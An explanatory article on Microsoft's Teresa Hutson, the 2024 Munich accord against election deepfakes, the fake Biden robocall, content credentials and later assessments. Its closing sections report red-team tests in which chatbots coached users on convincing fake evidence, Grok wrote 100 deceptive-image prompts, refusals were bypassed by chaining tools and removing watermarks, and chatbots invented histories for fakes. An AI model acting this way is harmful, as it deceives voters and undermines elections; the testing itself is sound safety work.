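# Teresa Hutson on AI deepfakes and the 2024 elections: the Munich accord and what followed

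## Teresa Hutson, Microsoft and the accord signed in Munich

Teresa Hutson is an American lawyer and a corporate vice president of Microsoft. In 2024 she led the company's Technology for Fundamental Rights group, where part of her work concerned deepfakes, which are realistic audio, video or images, made or altered with AI, that show people saying or doing things they did not. On 16 February, Microsoft and 19 other technology companies announced a voluntary agreement about deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of politicians, officials and executives. It is called the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. People have since argued about whether a voluntary promise was enough, and about how much, if at all, AI fakes and foreign operations affected that year's votes.

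Hutson came to the subject from employment law. She joined Microsoft from private practice in 2008 and later oversaw immigration and employment compliance as a deputy general counsel. By September 2023 she was running Technology for Fundamental Rights, which included responsible business practices, accessibility and internet access, according to *Teresa Hutson* (2023), a biography from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. She still held that role in September 2024, according to Concordia's *Teresa Hutson* (2024). Elections were only part of her job. Of the three posts Microsoft lists under her name for 2024, two deal with deceptive AI content and the third with bringing people online.

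In 2025 she took charge of a new Trusted Technology Group. GeekWire reported that Microsoft formed it by merging her old group with its Office of Responsible AI and the group that handled privacy, safety and regulatory affairs. That June, she and Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, introduced its second annual report on how it builds and governs AI, in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). She has since moved again, and an undated profile from the National Association of Women Lawyers lists her as general counsel for Microsoft's Technology and Services Group, where she advises on what the company builds, how it sells it and how it complies with the law.

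### The fake Biden call

Early 2024 was an anxious time for anyone who ran elections, because so many people would vote that year and convincing fakes were cheap to make. More than four billion people in over 40 countries would vote in 2024, according to the companies' press release, AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), Brad Smith, the company's president, described how its researchers had used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to make videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, though he speaks only a few words of either language.

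By then, American voters had received a fake of this kind. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, and went on, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." This was false, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

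The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructs the operation almost hour by hour. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the Saturday morning. The acquaintance, a street magician, ran it through ElevenLabs voice-cloning software and sent back two versions by 10:13. The price was $150. For the caller ID, Kramer then chose the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to lead a campaign for voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. A calling firm placed 9,581 calls before 7:15 on Sunday evening. In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2024), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire put the total at about 10,000 "and perhaps significantly more". Neither figure measures how many people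 listened to the end or how many stayed at home because of the call.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It counted $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls that its staff had verified, then doubled the total. The law it applied forbids misleading caller ID, regardless of what the caller says. The cloned voice helped to show that Kramer meant to defraud people, but the offence was using someone else's telephone number.

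A New Hampshire jury then acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Kramer had admitted to the calls, and testified that they were a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. On the suppression charge, the defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the state had held it in defiance of the national party. Five months later, in a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters, a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and barred similar conduct nationwide. Kramer refused to pay the voters or the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. The League calls the judgment a critical precedent, but the judge entered it by default because Kramer never appeared, so nobody argued the other side.

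### What the companies signed

The companies met in Munich less than four weeks after the call, before any of those rulings. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) pointed out that day, in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, that Congress had passed no law on AI in politics, which left AI companies largely to govern themselves.

Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) is short and depends mostly on one definition. The companies call their target "Deceptive AI Election Content", which covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that either fake or alter "the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials and other key people in an election, or give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

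The definition does not cover written text, so it excludes a chatbot's typed answer that gives a voter the wrong polling date. It also excludes cheapfakes, which are misleading media made without AI, for example by slowing down or mislabelling real footage. The Munich Security Conference text acknowledges that cheapfakes can serve the same purposes, but the commitments do not extend to them. The companies also left out models and demos intended for research or meant primarily for "business-to-business" use. They reasoned that these "present different risks", but did not explain how the risks differ.

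For what remained, the signatories committed themselves to eight steps. In plain words, they would:

1. develop technology against the fakes, including ways to recognise AI images and to attach provenance, which is information about who made a piece of media, when, with what tool and with what later changes;
2. assess their own AI models for ways in which people could abuse them to make election fakes;
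3. look for such fakes on their platforms;
4. respond to the ones they found;
5. share good practice with each other, and look into sharing tools and technical signals;
6. tell the public how they deal with the fakes;
7. keep talking to civil society groups, academics and other experts;
8. support efforts to teach the public about the problem.

The original wording of the list is weaker than the summary. The third step is "Seeking to detect" the fakes, so a company that looked and found none would have kept its word. The fourth is "Seeking to appropriately address" them, and each company decides what is appropriate, which might be a label or a published policy. On provenance, the companies were "Working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate", which qualifies the promise twice. Under the fifth step they would be "exploring pathways" to share their tools. The seventh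 begins with "Continuing", so a company that already held such meetings had nothing new to do. Only the second and sixth steps, on assessing models and informing the public, have no softening verb, and a company could arguably satisfy the sixth by putting its policy on a website.

Some of this caution was honest, since no company can promise to catch every fake, and the signatories conceded that no combination of tools could "fully mitigate" the risk. But they could still have made specific commitments about their efforts, such as a response time or a date for a public report. The accord has neither, and it provides for no auditor and no penalty. In the AI Elections Accord press release, the companies added that the commitments apply only where they are relevant to the services each one provides. All eight steps run "through 2024", so they lapsed about eight weeks after the American presidential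 election.

The New Hampshire call, which Smith cited on launch day as a sign of the growing problem, fits both halves of the accord's definition because it faked a candidate and gave false information about voting. ElevenLabs signed the accord, so the first two steps would have applied to the tool that made the voice, if it counted as a consumer product and not a business one. The steps on detection and response concern fakes "hosted on our online distribution platforms", so they would not have covered a telephone call. Lingo Telecom, which carried many of the calls and later agreed to pay $1 million to settle with the FCC, was not a signatory. Even a perfect provenance mark in the audio file would not have helped voters who heard the message by phone.

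The first 20 signatories included five social media companies (LinkedIn, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X) and five companies that mainly develop AI (OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Stability AI and ElevenLabs). Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Adobe also signed, as did the security companies McAfee and Trend Micro, the chip designer Arm, and two smaller firms, Truepic and Nota. O'Brien and Swenson called X one of the biggest surprises, because Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams, and noted that the image generator Midjourney was missing. They suggested that the accord's vague wording had probably helped attract such a varied group. The Munich Security Conference lists seven more companies and organizations that joined later: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, so it accounts for three of the 27 signatories.

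### Microsoft's own promises

That triple presence reflects an awkward position, which Smith described openly in Microsoft's launch-day post. Microsoft both makes tools that can create deepfakes and runs services that can spread them. It hosts AI models on Azure, its cloud computing service, sells synthetic voice technology and offers image generators in Copilot, Bing and Designer. It also runs LinkedIn and a large gaming network. Smith presented this dual role as an advantage because it let the company see the problem from start to finish. The role also gave Microsoft more to answer for than most signatories, and a stake in where the accord's limits fell. Azure's customers are largely businesses, and the signatories had excluded models meant primarily for business use.

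Smith then described, in noticeably firmer language, what Microsoft would do by itself. The company opened a web page that same day where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves. In describing the page, Smith did not mention election officials, whom the accord's definition also protects. Microsoft would "act quickly to remove and ban" content of the kind the accord describes from LinkedIn, its gaming network and other services, publish a policy setting out its standards, and create an appeals process for users who thought a removal was mistaken. It would also publish a new annual transparency report with data on how it applied its policies. From March, it would offer political candidates a signing service called Content Credentials as a Service, supported by a dedicated team, so that they could attach verifiable provenance data to their own media. Smith admitted that provenance was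 not sufficient alone, because bad actors can strip the data out.

The promise on removal goes beyond the accord, in which the companies did not commit to ban or remove deepfakes, as O'Brien and Swenson reported. The promise is qualified, since Microsoft would act "consistent with our policies and practices", and the relevant policy did not yet exist. Still, an outsider can check whether a web page, a policy, an appeals process, a yearly report and a signing service have appeared, while nobody can check whether a company was "seeking to" do something.

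At a panel in Munich, Smith said the accord would help to "manage this new reality" but would not completely solve the problem, according to GZERO Media's *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the 'new reality'*. In the launch-day post, Smith also called for new laws, arguing that "no one elected any tech executive or company to lead any country".

### Hutson's part in it

Smith wrote the launch-day post, spoke on the panel and supplied Microsoft's quotation for the press release. Hutson's name appears in neither the post nor the release. Given her job, she may have worked on the accord behind the scenes, but no public document shows that she negotiated or drafted any of it.

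Hutson's documented connection to the accord comes from before and after its launch. Three months earlier, on 7 November 2023, Smith and Hutson (2023) set out Microsoft's plans for the coming votes in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* and warned of efforts to influence or interfere with them. In April 2024, she announced wider access to the company's signing tools in *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* (Microsoft, 2024). There she mentions the accord as something the company had done and does not claim a personal role in it.

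The most direct link to the accord came in May, when Hutson announced a joint fund with OpenAI in *Microsoft and OpenAI launch Societal Resilience Fund* (2024). The fund was to pay for public education about AI through groups such as the older people's organisation AARP and International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. She described it as following through on commitments the two companies had made in the accord and to the White House. It most closely fits the accord's eighth step, on public awareness.

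## What Hutson argued about deepfakes, trust and regulation

Hutson set out her views in three company posts and two public conversations between November 2023 and November 2024. Throughout, she argued that good fakes are hard to spot, so honest speakers need a way to prove which material is theirs. She also argued for public education, a few firm laws and, increasingly over the year, rebuilding trust in institutions.

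The plan she published with Brad Smith in November 2023 began with four principles. Voters have a right to transparent and authoritative information about elections. Candidates should be able to show which content comes from their campaigns, and should have some recourse when people use AI to distort their likeness and deceive the public. Campaigns need affordable tools and training to deal with cyberattacks and AI, and election authorities need the means to run a secure vote.

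Smith and Hutson announced five steps. Microsoft would offer campaigns a service for signing their media, and a Campaign Success Team to advise them on AI and security. An Election Communications Hub would put election authorities in touch with the company's security staff in the weeks before a vote. Bing would direct people with questions about voting to reputable sites, with help from partners such as the National Association of State Election Directors. The company would also lobby for new laws, starting with the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators. They said the bill would ban using AI to make materially deceptive depictions of federal candidates in political advertisements, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms. Hutson publicly backed this binding rule on part of the problem three months before the companies signed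 the voluntary accord.

### What a signed photograph proves

The signing service uses Content Credentials, which are cryptographically signed provenance records. On 22 April 2024 Hutson opened a trial of the tools to political parties in the EU and news organisations worldwide, free through the end of the year. American campaigns already had access. The tools were a web application for adding credentials, a smartphone app that added them as the user took a picture or made a recording, and a public website where anyone could check a file. In the Microsoft post announcing the trial, Hutson wrote that people who see valid credentials "can be certain" that the newsroom, campaign or party named in them published the material.

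An example helps test the word "certain." Suppose a campaign photographer takes a picture of the candidate at a rally, and a colleague opens it in the web application. The software collects statements about the file, such as who created it and what edits they made, and computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's data. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file will get the same code, but changing even one pixel produces a different one. The software then signs the whole bundle with a private key, a secret number that only the campaign, or a service acting for it, should control. An outside authority issues a certificate that links the key to the campaign's name. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check websites, according to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025), which Microsoft co-founded and which publishes the standard. The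 signed bundle is called a manifest and is usually stored inside the image file.

A voter who has the file can now upload it to the checking website. The site verifies the signature, confirms that the certificate traces back to a list of trusted issuers, and recomputes the hash to compare it with the one in the manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft staff, describes three possible results: a manifest whose hash matches the file, a manifest whose hash does not match, or no manifest. Only the first is a valid credential in Hutson's sense.

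If someone uses ordinary software to paste a jeering crowd behind the candidate, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. It would fail in the same way if a newspaper had cropped the picture to fit a column. But editing software that supports the standard keeps a record of the original, lists the edit and adds a new signature, so a viewer can see both stages.

A screenshot defeats the system more simply, by creating a new file with no manifest for the website to check. Social media platforms often do similar damage by accident when they resize pictures, and C2PA acknowledges that platforms "routinely" remove or corrupt credentials. This is hard to reconcile with the "permanent record and context wherever it's published" that Smith and Hutson promised in their November 2023 post. One remedy is an invisible watermark containing an identifier that links to a stored copy of the manifest.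 But the screenshot's hash would still not match the stored one, and Young and colleagues advise against showing such uncertain matches to the general public.

A valid result proves that someone with control of the campaign's key signed this exact file. To call it "certain", one must also assume that nobody has stolen the key, that the authority checked who the campaign was, and that the website's list is up to date. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone makes an AI image, takes a screenshot to remove its credentials, and signs the result with a stolen certificate and a note saying that a camera captured it. A checking site could accept that image until somebody reported the theft.

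Something close to this happened in 2025, when Nikon revoked all its C2PA certificates after a contributor to a fan site showed that its cameras could sign images fraudulently, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Other checking sites went on accepting the false images, as Heise's *Photo news* reported. When Hutson wrote her post, C2PA still maintained its trust list internally. It launched the public programme that now vets products and certificate authorities in 2025. Young and colleagues also speak of certainty, but they word the claim better by limiting it to "under defined conditions", which they say a conventional offline camera cannot meet.

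Even a perfect credential shows only who released the content. A campaign could sign a deepfake of its opponent, and the credential would be valid. Hutson claimed certainty only about who released the content, not about whether it was true, and she added that credentials alone "are not a panacea" for deepfakes. She also noted that viewers see the editing history only from the moment the organisation adds its credentials. Viewers therefore have to trust the campaign about any earlier edits.

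A missing credential shows very little, since most files have never had one. The picture may be a fake, a genuine photograph from a camera that does not sign its files, or a signed photograph whose manifest a platform removed. Young and colleagues worry that as signing spreads, people will start to distrust anything unsigned, including a bystander's footage of an atrocity. They also describe how an opponent could use an AI tool to change a trivial patch of the genuine rally photograph, so that the tool truthfully records that AI modified the picture. A crude checking site might then label the whole photograph as AI-generated. They propose that sites show where the edit occurred, next to a thumbnail of the original.

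### The Societal Resilience Fund

On 7 May 2024, Hutson announced a $2 million fund with OpenAI, partly to raise awareness of signing tools, which are of little use to people who have never heard of them. Microsoft named four recipients. Older Adults Technology Services, part of AARP, said it got $450,000 to teach Americans aged 50 and over the basics of AI through courses and guides. International IDEA would train election authorities, civil society groups and people in the media around the world. C2PA would run a campaign to explain provenance and watermarks, and what people should expect to see of them. Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organisations, would update its guidelines for the responsible use of synthetic media.

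The sum was tiny relative to the problem Hutson described. She wrote that two billion people would vote that year, so it amounted to a tenth of a cent per voter. Some grants also served voters more directly than others. OATS would teach members of the public, while Partnership on AI would mostly improve guidance for the people who make and distribute synthetic media. Hutson did not say how many people the fund should reach or how to tell whether it had worked.

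### Trust and regulation at Aspen

Hutson said the most about trust on 19 July 2024, on a panel with Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. The transcript is in Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024). The moderator, Alex Ward of Politico, asked how the defence was doing against foreign operations that use AI. Hutson answered that "the nation state attacks haven't been that effective". She said foreign propagandists used whatever tools they had, including old-fashioned ones such as video editing. When a false story about an election circulates in public, she said, "the crowds actually help counter the narratives almost immediately", but she thought one-to-one contact was trickier.

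She did not explain why, but a likely reason is that other readers can reply publicly to a false post, while someone who gets a private message or a phone call has nobody else there to object. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire reached people this way.

Hutson gave no data for her claim about crowds. Later in the session, Ward said an unnamed government official had told him that only about 20 to 30% of people who received a piece of disinformation ever got the correction. That figure is weak evidence because it is second-hand and anonymous, but it points to a gap in her argument, since a crowd can rebut a lie within minutes without the rebuttal ever reaching the people who believed it.

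On the technical side, she returned to signing. If Russian operatives put a BBC logo on a video, she said, viewers should be able to find out whether it came from the BBC. Credentials can help, but only if viewers know that the BBC signs its videos and check for the signature, since the fake would have none.

Ward asked for a show of hands from people who would believe a company or a government that vouched for a piece of information. Hutson replied that technology companies, governments, the media and universities all had to win back trust through transparency, accountability and leadership. "These are human problems," she said. "They're not technology problems." This was quite a concession, because she had spent the spring promoting signing tools. A signature can prove that a statement came from a government, but it can't reassure a viewer who thinks the government is lying. When Ward later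 brought up the official's figure, Hutson returned to trust. She asked why lies take hold when the truth travels through the same channels, and suggested that perhaps people do not trust the person telling the truth.

Rice also thought the problem had roots outside technology, which "is rarely the cause of a problem", though it can make one worse. Her example was Stalin, who aimed one of his strongest American campaigns at Black Americans in the 1920s and 1930s, when they had many reasons to be disaffected. She thought foreign trolls now had similar grievances to exploit, so the country needed to address the disaffection as well as the tools.

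Rice was less keen on trust as a goal. She said that Americans are natural sceptics and that scepticism gives some protection against manipulation. She also explained failed corrections differently, saying that the first thing people hear sticks. As an example, she recalled a false story that the US military had flushed a Koran down a toilet, which spread across the Middle East while officials were still checking whether it was true. Faster corrections would help if she was right, but not if people distrust whoever issues them.

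On regulation, Ward noted that the Republican platform favoured letting companies lead. Hutson said Microsoft had called for regulation and wanted "some rules of the road", but not separate rules from each state, because "50 states regulating this will make business impossible". She thought everyone could agree on a ban on fake sexual images made without consent, including those of teenage girls.

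Rice advised the companies to be careful what they asked for, since "regulators will regulate, even if they don't understand what they're regulating". She wanted to educate lawmakers before they acted, and worried about a split in which America innovated and Europe regulated. Hutson's position is reasonable for a national market, and it also suits a company that would rather comply with one law than fifty. But Congress had passed no law on AI in politics when the companies signed the accord, so holding out for federal rules could easily have meant having none in time for the November vote.

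### The liar's dividend

Hutson spoke with Tony Maciulis of GZERO Media in a 25-minute session at the Paris Peace Forum on 11 November 2024, six days after the American presidential election. GZERO presented the conversation in partnership with Microsoft, so the setting was friendly. GZERO Media's *Rebuilding post-election trust in the age of AI* mixes her words with the host's. It paraphrases her as saying that deepfakes did not significantly alter electoral outcomes, which may be stronger or weaker than what she said. Her direct quotes are about trust. She said that "people are less confident in what they're seeing online" and that the information ecosystem "is a bit polluted". She recommended content credentials as part of the solution.

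GZERO also reported her fear that sexual deepfakes of women in public life might put women off seeking leadership roles. Such images may deter a woman from running for office even if every viewer knows they are fake, so provenance data offers her little protection. This harm is a better case for the kind of ban Hutson had supported at Aspen.

The same summary calls the general loss of confidence the "liar's dividend", which stretches the term. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) used it more narrowly, for the benefit a person gets by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. A sceptical public makes this easier. They also predicted that the dividend would grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. If they are right, a programme like the Societal Resilience Fund could help liars as well as voters, unless it also teaches people how to recognise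 what is real.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested the narrow version. Between February 2021 and November 2022 they ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant saw a real scandal over offensive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some read about the remarks and others watched them on video. In four of the experiments the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In making that claim, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. The researchers then asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

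Across the four experiments, falsely calling a written report fake raised a politician's support by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when the politician blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34% for one who called the report fake. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less opposed.

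The tactic worked mainly against text, and politicians don't need deepfakes to claim that a written story is false. For video, the researchers made four comparisons, and calling the footage a deepfake produced a clear gain in only one of them. That gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, came when politicians blamed their opponents in the November 2022 experiment.

In the remaining experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared claiming misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The misinformation claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over the plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. This raises a doubt about how much the claim adds, since politicians may benefit simply from denying a scandal, as they did long before AI. A fact-check also eliminated the gain in the one experiment that included it. Participants saw the scandal and the rebuttal almost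 together, which probably made the rebuttal more effective than it would be in a real campaign.

These results support the strict claim for written scandals, but give it only slight support for video. They do not support the looser claim. Falsely crying misinformation did not reduce participants' trust in the media compared with staying silent, though only about a quarter to a third of the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with. The researchers also did not test Hutson's statement in Paris that deepfakes themselves have made people less confident in what they see online. Testing that would require exposing people to deepfakes or tracking their confidence as deepfakes spread.

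Chesney and Citron's warning about education is harder to judge. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the November 2022 experiment, the only one to show a gain against video. Schiff and colleagues suggest growing awareness as a possible reason for that gain, but the experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and drew its participants from a different survey company. The researchers did not test audio alone, the form the fake Biden call took.

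## Whether the companies kept a voluntary promise

The first argument for the accord is how quickly companies agreed to it. Within weeks of the fake Biden call, companies that make AI tools or run the platforms where fakes spread had agreed on a shared list of tasks that no American federal law required. It mattered that both groups signed, because a provenance record attached by an image generator doesn't help voters if the site where the picture ends up ignores it. By September 2024, OpenAI was adding C2PA provenance data to every image from its DALL·E 3 generator, and TikTok and LinkedIn had begun to read such data and label the pictures, according to the companies' own entries in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*. ElevenLabs, whose software had cloned Biden's voice, wrote that it was expanding the tools that stop users from cloning major candidates' voices.

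It is harder to say how much of this the accord caused. Meta's entry included a disclosure rule for political advertisers that the company had introduced the month before the Munich accord. LG AI Research listed a chatbot for LG employees because it cites its sources, although the accord does not cover text.

### Microsoft's account of itself

Microsoft reported on its progress twice in 2024. In May, Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories asking what they had done. Microsoft answered nine questions in a letter that Hutson signed. It reported again in September, in its entry in the progress update. By then, most of the concrete measures Brad Smith had promised on launch day were in place.

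Microsoft had a page for reporting deepfakes and had expanded it to cover fakes about how, when or where to vote. By September, election authorities could also report fakes that targeted them. Microsoft also had the promised policy, and Hutson quoted its ban on "deceptive generative AI election content". The signing service was running, and election authorities could use it as well as campaigns and newsrooms. Microsoft went beyond the accord in one respect. The accord exempted models meant for business use, but Microsoft added credentials to images from its business tools on Azure as well as from its consumer tools.

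Neither document mentions two of Smith's promises, the appeals process and the yearly report with enforcement data. Warner did not ask about either by name, so Microsoft may still have kept them. More importantly, neither document gives the number of fakes that candidates reported, the number that Microsoft removed or the time it took. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether it did "act quickly to remove and ban" fakes.

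The figures Microsoft did give mostly measure activity. Hutson expected the company to hold hundreds of training sessions for political groups by the American election, with nearly 1,000 participants. By September it had held more than 150 sessions in 23 countries and counted more than 4,700 participants, almost five times the number Hutson had expected. It also said its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached over 350 million people and produced almost three million "engagements". That is less than one engagement for every hundred people reached, and Microsoft gave no measure of whether any of those people became better at recognising a fake.

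Warner's last question was whether Microsoft would commit to joining a common database of offending content. Hutson did not answer yes or no. She described existing schemes in which companies share hashes of child abuse and terrorist material, and pointed out that these rely on clear shared categories of harm. Her point is reasonable in general, because a satirical clip might break one company's rules and not another's. But the signatories had written a shared definition of Deceptive AI Election Content three months earlier, so they were better placed than most to start such a database.

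### The critics

Free Press, an American media reform group, dismissed the accord on the day the companies signed it. Nora Benavidez, a lawyer for the group, said in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024) that technology companies pledge themselves to vague standards every election cycle "and then fail to fully deliver". The group had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023. The three companies laid off more than 40,000 people in that period, with significant cuts among content moderators. Benavidez wanted human reviewers who know the local language and context, and doubted that companies could fix the problem with more technology. The count of dropped policies is the stronger part of the argument, since it shows how easily a company can withdraw a safeguard it adopted voluntarily.

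The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, called the companies' pledges "entirely unenforceable" and complained that they contained no way to gauge progress, as quoted in CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections*. Lawrence Norden of the center and the scholar David Evan Harris had asked for monthly public reports on new policies and spending on detection, and suggested that the companies also publish how many staff worked on elections and how much content they had blocked. Warner told reporters in May 2024 that it was time for the companies to "show us the beef".

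Dave Leichtman, Microsoft's director of corporate civil responsibility, told CyberScoop he was confident that the companies would meet their commitments. He said he hoped the Brennan Center would look back after the election and agree that they had.

### The Brennan Center's ratings

The Brennan Center agreed only in part. For *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, published in February 2025, its staff collected the companies' replies to Warner, their entries on the accord's website and their answers to a request the center sent to all 27 signatories in December 2024. Staff rated each company on each of the eight commitments in each of these three rounds. They rated a commitment as met "per self-report", partly met, or not met, and they counted it as not met if the company provided no information. They marked a commitment as not applicable if it made no sense for the company's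 products, so they did not expect the chip designer Arm to have a policy on deepfakes. Each company's final score on a commitment was its best from the three rounds.

Even on these terms, the reporting was patchy. About 85% of the companies responded to Warner, but only 12 responded to the center. The center counted fewer than half as having written for the accord's website, although the page has entries from 14. Across the three rounds, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe anything they had done.

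Microsoft did comparatively well. It was one of six companies that responded in all three rounds, along with ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, OpenAI and TikTok, and the center listed it among the big companies that had reported progress on multiple commitments. Across all the signatories, a substantial share of the scores were only partial, often because a company had made a claim without enough detail to support it.

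According to the method appendix of the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the center's staff "assumed good faith" and used only the companies' replies and the web pages linked in them. They did not check whether any of the claims were true, so a rating of "met" means that a company described enough specific actions.

Google earned a "met" on public education for its reply to Warner, which listed election information panels and a €25 million investment in media literacy. It earned only a partial rating for a vague sentence about the same commitment on the accord's website. The lower rating does not necessarily mean that Google had done less by September, because the website statement gave less detail.

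The ratings can therefore be too low or too high. A company that worked hard but reported nothing would score badly, and missing reports accounted for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings. A company could also score well by describing in detail safeguards that do not work. So the assessment is good evidence of how open the companies were, but weak evidence of whether anyone stopped a deepfake. The center blamed the accord's design for much of this and proposed that companies in any future accord pay into a fund for independent audits.

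When Warner asked about detection, Hutson cited Microsoft's partnership with TrueMedia, a nonprofit that let journalists and governments check for free whether an image or video was fake. Microsoft had given TrueMedia tools, staff and data. The appendix also records that TrueMedia stopped operating on 14 January 2025 and released its technology as open source.

### No successor for 2026

By then the accord had expired too. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve*, published in February 2025, urged companies to replace their seasonal election measures with permanent ones. It called for steady staffing for safety teams, published figures on enforcement, regular product testing, data for independent researchers and continued cooperation between companies.

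Warner tried again in March 2026, before that year's midterm elections. He wrote to Microsoft and to several companies that had never signed the accord, including Midjourney, Canva and Reddit, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*. He asked companies to notify victims of impersonation quickly and to screen uploads for provenance data. He also again proposed a database of offending media, this time one the public could search.

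In June, 24 civil rights, voting and other advocacy groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections (Verified Voting, *A Call to Tech Companies*, 2026). They also asked for figures on election-related problems and enforcement before and after the November vote. The groups noted that companies had carried out the 2024 commitments unevenly and that several platforms had since cut back their election programmes, but they still called the commitments "an important starting place".

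The companies made their own plans instead. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared those published by 10 June. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, the company was adding C2PA data and an invisible watermark to media made with its tools, refusing political advertisements, and banning the use of its products for mass campaign messaging. Google let candidates request the removal of AI imagery of themselves from YouTube, according to its *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. Anthropic, whose models do not generate images, audio or video, concentrated on directing voters to reliable information and catching misuse.

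Bernard found no updated plan from Microsoft, but the company published one before the vote. It announced new steps to support election officials and campaigns, and reused its 2024 slogan for a public guide, *AI literacy for voters*. The guide tells people to treat a chatbot's answer as a starting point, to confirm polling places and deadlines with their election office, and not to judge a picture by its appearance alone. It says Microsoft joined the accord in 2024 and presents the company's work on C2PA as part of the same commitments.

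The companies do not appear to have signed a joint successor to the 2024 accord. The June letter asked them to return to the 2024 text, which would have been odd if they had replaced it, and Bernard found only separate plans.

### Testing the products

In 2026 the Brennan Center began testing the companies' products instead of relying on what the companies wrote. The main study ran from February to August. Norden described it in an interview with Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), and a colleague gave further details in October.

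The written answers were better than Norden had feared. The testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud to six chatbots. All six rejected every theory, even under repeated pressure. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, correctly explained why nobody could rig an election by bribing one worker, then added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

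The image tests went worse. The testers first asked chatbots how to make fake evidence convincing, and all of them helped. They then asked for 100 prompts that would produce such evidence in any image tool. Most chatbots refused, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote all 100 after stating that its rules did not forbid election disinformation. When the testers ran the prompts, every tool produced what Norden called "at least a decent number" of deceptive images or other media. This shows that the safeguards fail, but not how often. The results included a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a fabricated raid on a voter registration drive, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

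Some refusals were easy to get around. A slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered one watermarked as fictional, and the faster version then removed the watermark on request. Runway, a video and image tool, made an image of a man tampering with mail but left out the ballots, which Google's Gemini then added.

The testers also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether the images were real. Most of the chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves, and some invented a history for the picture or credited it to a real photographer.

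*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that when the center repeated the image tests in October, only one of the six companies had made real improvements. That company was evidently OpenAI, since ChatGPT now answered the prompts with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

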